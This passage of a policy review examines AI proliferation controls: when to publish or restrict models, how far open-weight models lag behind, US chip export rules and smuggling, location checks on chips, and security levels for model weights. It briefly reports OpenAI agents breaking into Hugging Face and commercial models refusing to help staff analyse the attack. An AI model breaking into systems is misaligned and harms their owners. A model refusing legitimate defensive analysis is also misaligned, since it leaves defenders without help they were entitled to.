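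On those figures, the adversary has a 61% chance of having the capability after a year of restriction, and the defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the model at the start would have raised both to 100%, so the defender would have gained more. Commey proves more generally that restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

That alone does not justify publication. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so publication gives them nearly all of it at once. The capability may also be much more useful for attack than for defence, in which case adversaries can gain more from publication than defenders, even if the adversaries would soon have found a substitute.

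Commey's analysis of head starts is probably the most useful part for judging a policy. Giving a model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. The length of a head start is therefore a poor guide to its value. Suppose that defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and adversaries need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then has only an 11% chance of working, and extending it indefinitely would barely raise that chance.

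Commey compared the four options by assigning numbers to the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and the disadvantage of being unable to recall a published model. With the starting values, the best policy was a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards was a close second, and controlled access was third. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publication with minimal safeguards in 7%.

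Commey chose the model's inputs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not the odds that each policy is right. Controlled access won 32% of the time when Commey widened the input ranges and 8% when Commey narrowed them. Commey also assumes that open release brings larger general benefits, such as privacy and competition, than controlled access does. The ranking depends partly on that assumption, since controlled access won about 31% of cases where Commey made those benefits small and 6 or 7% where they were large.

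Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of cases where opportunistic attackers did little harm, but in 38% of cases where they did a great deal. The speed of sophisticated adversaries mattered less, moving the share from 25% to 13%. Disputes about restriction may therefore depend less on how fast China can catch up than on what thousands of unskilled people would do with the model, which nobody has measured well.

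One real case suggests that restrictions sometimes hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. Commey treats this only as an illustration, since no one knows how often such refusals happen or how long they delay a response.

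### Whether small developers ever catch up

In Commey's model, everyone eventually gets an adequate substitute. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) examine whether this holds for a developer whose spending stays fixed while the leaders' spending grows exponentially. They assume that both benefit from the same progress in chips and algorithms, and conclude that the answer depends on how one measures ability.

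If the measure has a ceiling, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, the small developer eventually catches up. Fogelson and colleagues call such a measure "meek", after the saying that the meek will inherit the earth. If the measure has no ceiling, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of training compute, which is very slow. Otherwise the gap never fully closes, and they call the measure "mighty".

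The same pair of models can fall on both sides of this line. Suppose that the leader's model makes a mistake on 0.1% of the steps in a task, the small developer's model makes one on 1%, and any mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the leader's model succeeds 99% of the time and the small developer's 90%. If both developers then cut their error rates tenfold, the success rates rise to 99.9% and 99%, a difference that few users would notice. But the gap between the longest tasks that the two models can finish half the time grows tenfold, because the leader's limit rises from about 690 steps to about 6,900 and the small developer's from about 69 to about 690.

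A government therefore has to decide whether it cares about a fixed level of ability or about being ahead, which is close to Toner's choice between a fixed-capability target and a frontier target. Small developers will eventually reach any fixed level, and Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on computing can only delay them. If the government cares about being ahead, such limits might preserve a gap for as long as they hold.

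Improvements in defence complicate this, because a criminal with a model that was dangerous last year may face defenders with a much better one. Whether the old model is still dangerous depends on how widely defenders use the new one, so Commey's question about who has access is relevant here too.

The mathematics describes the very long run and gives no dates. Even on measures where the gap eventually narrows, it usually widens first, so it might only widen during a five-year policy. The leaders may also keep their best methods secret, which would slow everyone else. The argument covers only developers who train their own models, so a theft or an open release could close any gap immediately.

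### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers have no good measurements of theft rates or of how quickly defenders find substitutes. But they can measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and most recent estimates fall between three and seven months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Any such figure therefore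 depends partly on when the researcher looks.

The lag in hacking ability appears to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, reports that the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, also from Epoch AI, explains that these mostly test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

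The difference in subject explains some of the gap between three months and six or seven. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking when it appeared, and a jump that large takes followers longer to match. But open-weight models do not always lag further behind in hacking than in other things. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was comparable to a closed model from December 2025 overall and to one from February 2026 at hacking.

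Barry's figure also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. The two performed about equally, which suggests a lag of about five months.

An average over many tests can hide a large weakness in one of them. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the main Artificial Analysis index, a different one from Raschka's, probably misrepresents the true frontier, and that open models are likely to stay close only in coding. Results on unusual tasks also suggest that progress is uneven. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

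Other researchers measure the length of task that a model can complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to estimate that open models are about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The results depend on how much text a model may process. When the researchers raised the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens, or fragments of words, to ten million, the length of task it could complete rose from about three hours to over ten. The estimated lag might also change with the limit.

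Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months on general tasks. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to the other estimates. It also estimates that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. At that ratio, the gap is less than an hour when closed models can complete two-hour tasks, but more than eight hours when they can complete twenty-hour tasks. The capability gap can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays steady, as Fogelson and colleagues would predict.

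Estimates also disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI put the general lag at three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put it slightly higher the following May. Over roughly the same period, AISI saw the lag in hacking shrink from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Anyone who quotes a single figure as proof that open models are catching up or falling behind has probably chosen the one that suits their argument.

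### What a lag can't prove

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Even if he was right, we can't tell from his estimate how far behind China would have been with unlimited access to American chips.

In Raschka's data for 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Export controls don't stop Amazon from buying chips in the United States, so something else must explain its lag. Perhaps Amazon tried less hard or held back a better model. If an American company can be six months behind without any control on its chips, a three-month lag in China doesn't prove that controls caused it.

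Developers also create lags on purpose. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. In 2019 OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, as part of a voluntary staged release.

The lag between two models also differs from the wait that any particular actor faces. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a state that keeps its best system secret could be closer to the frontier than its public models are. A lone hacker may be further from it, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, and most people who download it can't use it until someone makes a smaller version or rents them the machines.

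A short lag also doesn't prove that a control has failed. Without the control, the lag might have been shorter, or the follower might have taken the lead. As a rough estimate from the cost formula, if training costs halve every six and a half months, a developer that trailed by four months and relied only on falling costs would need about two-thirds of the leader's budget. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than the leading American ones, so if they are only a few months behind, they are probably also learning from published research, copying other models' answers or using their computing power more efficiently. A control on chips leaves most of those routes open, and its effect depends on how much faster the same developers would have moved with more chips.

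## Restricting the sale of AI chips

The United States has limited sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, so chip controls have a longer record than most other controls on AI. The government has changed the rules nearly every year, often because Nvidia or its customers had found a legal way around them.

### Why chips are easier to hold than files

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is practical to control, none of which applies to model weights. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a building full of machines and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can forbid companies to supply the chips. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count a chip's operations.

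Few companies can make these chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of those AI developers use, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from idling. The very few suppliers of this memory include Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean.

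US export law also covers some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how officials used this power in 2020 against any factory that made chips for the Chinese company Huawei with American equipment. They later applied it to AI chips and chip-making machines more generally, and negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands for matching limits on the machines.

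### How the thresholds work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, defines restricted chips by their performance. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels out that advantage. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

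Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 rule required a licence only if a chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions.

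The condition on links made some sense, because thousands of chips must constantly swap results when they train a large model together. But it also let Nvidia comply simply by slowing the links on its H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800, to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia sold the result in China as the H800, which was legal for about a year despite having more than three times the rule's threshold for processing performance. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand of them and adapted its software to make up for the slow links.

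In October 2023 BIS removed the condition on links, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a designer could have divided a powerful chip into several small ones, each under the limit, and wired them together. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

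Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, just under 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
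| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

TPP does not account for memory. This is a serious omission because the speed at which a finished model answers questions often depends more on how fast the memory delivers data than on how fast the chip does arithmetic. The H20 was a weak chip for training, but it kept its fast memory and so was good for running models.

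The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign branches. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that sellers now needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the chips were going.

### The Diffusion Rule and the H200

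In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the global supply of AI chips with the AI Diffusion Rule, which put countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners were exempt from licensing. Most other countries could buy chips, but the rule capped the total computing power each company could install in each country. Data centres that passed a security review could get a general authorisation. For the last tier, which included China, Russia and North Korea, officials would reject applications by default.

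The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The replacement took eighteen months, and in the meantime companies were unsure which older rules still applied. At the end of May 2026, BIS had to confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

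The policy on sales to China changed even faster. In spring 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 after all. Nvidia then sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the quarter before, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In August the government approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December it agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% fee.

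The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and its equivalents with case-by-case review. Applicants had to meet conditions on American supply, the buyer's security and independent testing in the United States.

Allowing exports of the H200 removed most of the restriction on chip quality. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the strongest Nvidia chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the strongest chip the company could export before the decision, but only 3.54 times that of the H200, the strongest it could export afterwards.

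The fees, which now give the US Treasury a quarter of a chip's price, are hard to justify on security grounds because they do not make the chip less useful to a foreign army. They may also be illegal. When the fee was still 15%, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute bars BIS from charging for licences.

### Smuggling

A pallet of servers is small enough to smuggle. In August 2025, federal prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living in California with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged shipments began in October 2022, the same month as the controls, and continued for almost three years. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) also describes a much larger case, in which police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business,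 on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China by the same route, with paperwork that misstated who would use them.

Rajaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $40,000 each, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300, that would be 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year if smuggling continued at the same pace. The real number is probably lower, because smugglers charge extra and servers contain other expensive parts. Even 100,000 chips would be only about 2% of what Nvidia sold in 2025. They could still be important to China, because they would equal an eighth of the number of AI chips Huawei produced that year, and each would be about three times as powerful as Huawei's best.

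Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that some members of Congress had already criticised Nvidia for not stopping Chinese buyers from getting round the controls through other countries.

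Exporters are generally liable for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the buyer planned to divert the goods. They are not allowed to ignore obvious warning signs, but a chip can pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a small reseller before it reaches a user. Each additional company makes it harder to show that anyone at the start of the chain knew about the diversion.

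### Checking where a chip is

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) surveys ten ways to check on exported chips and rates inspections of data centres as highly effective. But inspections are slow and expensive, and BIS is a small agency with old technology. Smugglers can also prepare for them. A 2026 indictment accuses three men linked to the server company Super Micro of sending real servers to China and replacing them with dummies that had the right labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the servers work.

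A cheaper method checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, since the network may be busy. Avellar and Grunewald think a version of this could be ready in about a year using security features that chips already have. The method would not help while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship.

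Busy networks are the main difficulty in locating a chip by timing its replies. A signal takes about one millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre and back. In Rajaraman and colleagues' simulation of ordinary 5G, normal delays varied by 39 milliseconds, enough for a smuggler to hide almost 4,000 kilometres of extra cable. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and using a faster type of connection. In the simulation, this cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres of cable, which is too little for a chip in southern China to pass for one in Malaysia.

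The same design would let a chip work only while it held a short-lived permit, so a smuggled chip would stop working when its permit expired. But nobody has built it, and it would not affect the millions of chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware to meter a chip's work would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. By then China may make more of its own chips, which would work without an American permit.

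### Renting chips abroad

Location checks also don't detect the simplest way around the controls. A Chinese company can use chips over the internet while they stay in a permitted country such as Indonesia. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* describes how the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, obtained 15,000 through a Japanese provider in contracts worth $1.2 billion.

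The Diffusion Rule would have restricted such arrangements, but the government dropped it without replacing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to remote access. The administration then acted on its own in November with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

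Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a volume is significant if its total TPP exceeds 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or a little over 200 B300s. INF Tech's rented cluster would be more than seven times the limit at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip. If chips in training achieve 30% of their maximum speed, a cluster at the limit would take about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The limit is therefore low enough to stop anyone from training a frontier model on one rented cluster.

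The rule adds together the computing power of data centres only if they share work over a network. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers. It would struggle to train one large model on them, but it could run experiments or serve customers. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. These can run on the same chips as other AI models, so somebody has to check what the customer is actually using the chips for. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the capacity that cloud companies give each client, but so far this is only a proposal.

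The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file reports. An honest Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia does not need. The rule is much narrower than the Diffusion Rule, which the same document finally rescinds, but it restores controls on third countries and remote access, two of the older rule's main concerns.

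The government at least gave reasons and a numerical limit that companies can apply to themselves, but the drafting process was unusual. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so the first evidence of whether the rule works will come in 2027.

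### How large the computing gap is

Despite the leaks, China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest for AI. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite photographs, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. They used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but they would still be far smaller than Colossus 2.

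Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a site with a fourteenth of the record capacity is almost 27 months behind. This is consistent with the historical record, as the largest site in August 2024 had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. By this measure, China's hardware is more than two years behind, while its best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones.

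Chips constrain China's AI industry more than electricity or buildings do. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. The gap in chip production is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output is equivalent to 23 million H100s and Huawei's to 880,000.

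Export controls probably explain much of this difference. Without the best lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does, and Epoch AI expects that to continue until at least 2030. Memory currently limits Huawei even more. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

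Chinese companies have acknowledged the problem. In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Chinese technology leaders were trying to lower expectations about the race with America. A Huawei executive had claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. But Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reports that Huawei postponed plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for customers at home.

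This shortage weakens one of the main arguments for selling American chips to China. Supporters of sales, including Nvidia, hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on American products and deny Huawei the market. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, imported chips will mostly add to China's supply rather than replace Huawei's sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, and more than three times as much as Huawei's output for 2026.

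Nvidia's argument is stronger in the long run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, a major reason developers prefer Nvidia. If developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to help fix the alternatives. A control that preserves the gap for five years could therefore make it easier to close over the following ten.

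### Good models on fewer chips

Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models in the world, even though the computing gap alone would have put them years behind. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware, and that trying to use Huawei's chips had delayed its next model. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips have started to run some popular models.

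Training on Chinese chips is also becoming possible. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) covers a report by the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX that its new chip beats the H200 on selected measures. This is weak evidence because the company chose the measures itself, and a good design is of limited use if China can't produce the chip in large numbers.

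A country with far fewer chips than its rivals can still train a strong model, because one model requires only a small share of the world's chips. If Horinger's chips achieved 30% of their maximum speed, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. Colossus 2 would need three or four days. A developer with more chips can try many more ideas, recover more quickly from a failed run and serve more customers, but one with fewer can still train the model. A run ten times larger would take Colossus 2 five weeks and Horinger about sixteen months, which is too long to be practical. Chip controls therefore delay the largest training runs most.

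Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last. They argue that restrictions encourage the excluded country to innovate, and that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. Their main example is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the machines from America and continental Europe. The comparison has limits, because a skilled worker could emigrate and rebuild a spinning machine from memory, but no single engineer could do the same with an advanced lithography machine. China also adopted a national plan to build an independent chip industry in 2014, well before the controls, so the controls can't be the only reason for its progress.

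The evidence suggests the controls have denied China a lot of computing power but slowed its model development much less. They probably also limit how many people can use Chinese models at once and how many AI agents the Chinese state could run. They slow individuals and criminal groups only indirectly, by delaying open releases.

Limits on chipmaking machines and memory seem to have done more lasting good than limits on the chips themselves. Nvidia redesigned its chips, smugglers moved them, and the government then agreed to let them be sold. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026, which would allow a better test. If Chinese models are still only a few months behind American ones in 2028, without large imports or rented chips, it will be hard to argue that computing power is the chokepoint American policy has assumed.

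## Guarding model weights and restricting their publication

Limits on chips make a frontier model harder to train, but anyone who obtains the finished weights can skip the training. Outsiders can get the weights by stealing them or because the developer publishes them. Theft is easier to address politically, because the developer and its government both want to prevent it. Restricting publication stops a developer from doing something it wants to do, and denies the model to honest users as well as dangerous ones.

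### Five levels of protection against theft

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. A system at a given security level, or SL, would probably withstand the matching group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
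|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states, in a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

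The two lowest levels mostly require what any careful company does, such as updating software promptly and controlling who can log in. Beyond that, Nevo and colleagues advise laboratories to keep every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, let far fewer people access them, and run a programme to detect disloyal staff. They also recommend confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor decrypts the weights only while using them. The highest levels need completely isolated networks and special hardware that outputs the model's answers without releasing the weights. Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not achievable at the time and that laboratories would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

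Another measure for the highest levels is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building, which works because the weight files are so large. A model the size of Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If the secure network could send out only one megabyte a second, copying them would take 32 days, but the connection could still carry about 250,000 tokens of ordinary answers a second. Compression would shorten the copying time somewhat, but the defenders would still have weeks to notice.

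Laboratories do not publicly state which level they have reached, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres published by the research group FAR.AI, had to offer a personal estimate. Anthropic came fairly close to stating its level in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 with what it described as more than 100 security controls. These included limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The company said the measures should stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from that claim. This roughly matches RAND's third level, SL3, except that SL3 also covers insiders.

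Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's security levels to set its goals. It recommended SL2 for a model that could greatly assist a cyberattack and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. SL5, the top level, is still mostly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to write down the level's requirements, says that frontier laboratories need a standard that also protects their productivity. Researchers who can reach the weights only through an isolated network will work more slowly, and a company racing its competitors may not accept that.

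Weight security matters most against states, which are also the attackers that laboratories are least able to stop. A state that stole each new model as soon as its developer finished it would stay at the frontier without needing the chips to train its own, whereas one that waited for open releases would stay several months behind. In the invented example with several routes to a capability, closing off theft added only about ten days, because someone would usually publish a similar model first. That example covered a single capability, so it does not measure the benefit of preventing repeated theft.

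Even if a company protected its model weights perfectly, the methods used to produce them would still be exposed. A later RAND report points out that a company can keep its weights in one place, but the know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

### Why a release is permanent

The filters, monitoring and bans that protect a hosted model depend on controlling access, so, as UK AISI explains, nobody can apply them to every copy once the weights are public. The remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the model, chiefly its refusal of harmful requests. Refusal is encoded in the weights, so anyone who has them can train it away.

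*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that existing rules aren't ready for models that can't be recalled once published and whose safeguards can be removed. It also argues that a simple choice between open and closed is too crude.

Published weights cannot be recalled, so releasing them should meet a higher standard than hosting a model. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm a month. If the model is hosted and the company withdraws it after a month, the harm totals $10 million, but if the weights are public and defenders need two years to make the model harmless, it totals $240 million. For the same benefits, the developer of the open-weight model should therefore accept only one twenty-fourth of the probability of such harm that the developer of the hosted model would accept.

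But if another developer would have published an equally capable model four months later, most of the harm would have happened anyway, and the first release accounts for only $40 million of it. Permanence is therefore a strong argument for holding back a model only when it is far ahead of everything else available. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on AI regulation, treats irreversibility as the best argument for blocking an open release, but would still require extraordinary evidence of a serious danger that safeguards in products and rules on use couldn't prevent in time.

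### The American licence for closed weights

The US government has tried once to put model weights themselves under export control. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the US list of controlled goods, under the code 4E091. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes this as a worldwide licence requirement. In practice, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, the weights could not go to China, Russia or other countries under arms embargoes. In other foreign countries, only companies with headquarters in the United States or a close partner country could store them, in data centres that met strict standards for computer security, physical security, staff and suppliers.

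Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's reason, that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The exemption made little difference at first. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would have been below the threshold anyway. But the exemption also meant that a developer who needed a licence to send a model's weights to a single foreign data centre could avoid the requirement by publishing them.

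The control was never properly tested. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* still described 4E091 as unenforced after the events of June 2026. BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. Officials used a different theory when they wanted to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. Mayer Brown notes that they appeared to treat the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as the controlled item.

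If BIS had enforced 4E091, it would probably have been most useful as a security standard. A licence requirement wouldn't stop thieves, and no large American company was planning to send its best weights to China. But American companies do run models in foreign data centres, and a rule that made weights harder to steal from them would have addressed a real weakness.

### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

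President Biden's 2023 order also called for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration published its report in July 2024. The report listed benefits such as a wider range of developers, and found too little evidence to justify restricting publication at that time. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

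The test behind this advice was marginal risk, which ComplexDiscovery traces to a December 2023 policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst should:

1. name the threat and who would carry it out
2. estimate the risk that already exists without open models
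3. describe the defences that already exist
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk
5. ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

When they applied this to misuses ranging from phishing emails to biological weapons, they found that the research of the time was usually too limited to establish how much risk open models added. That was a fair criticism of people who were certain of disaster, but it didn't show that the added risk was small.

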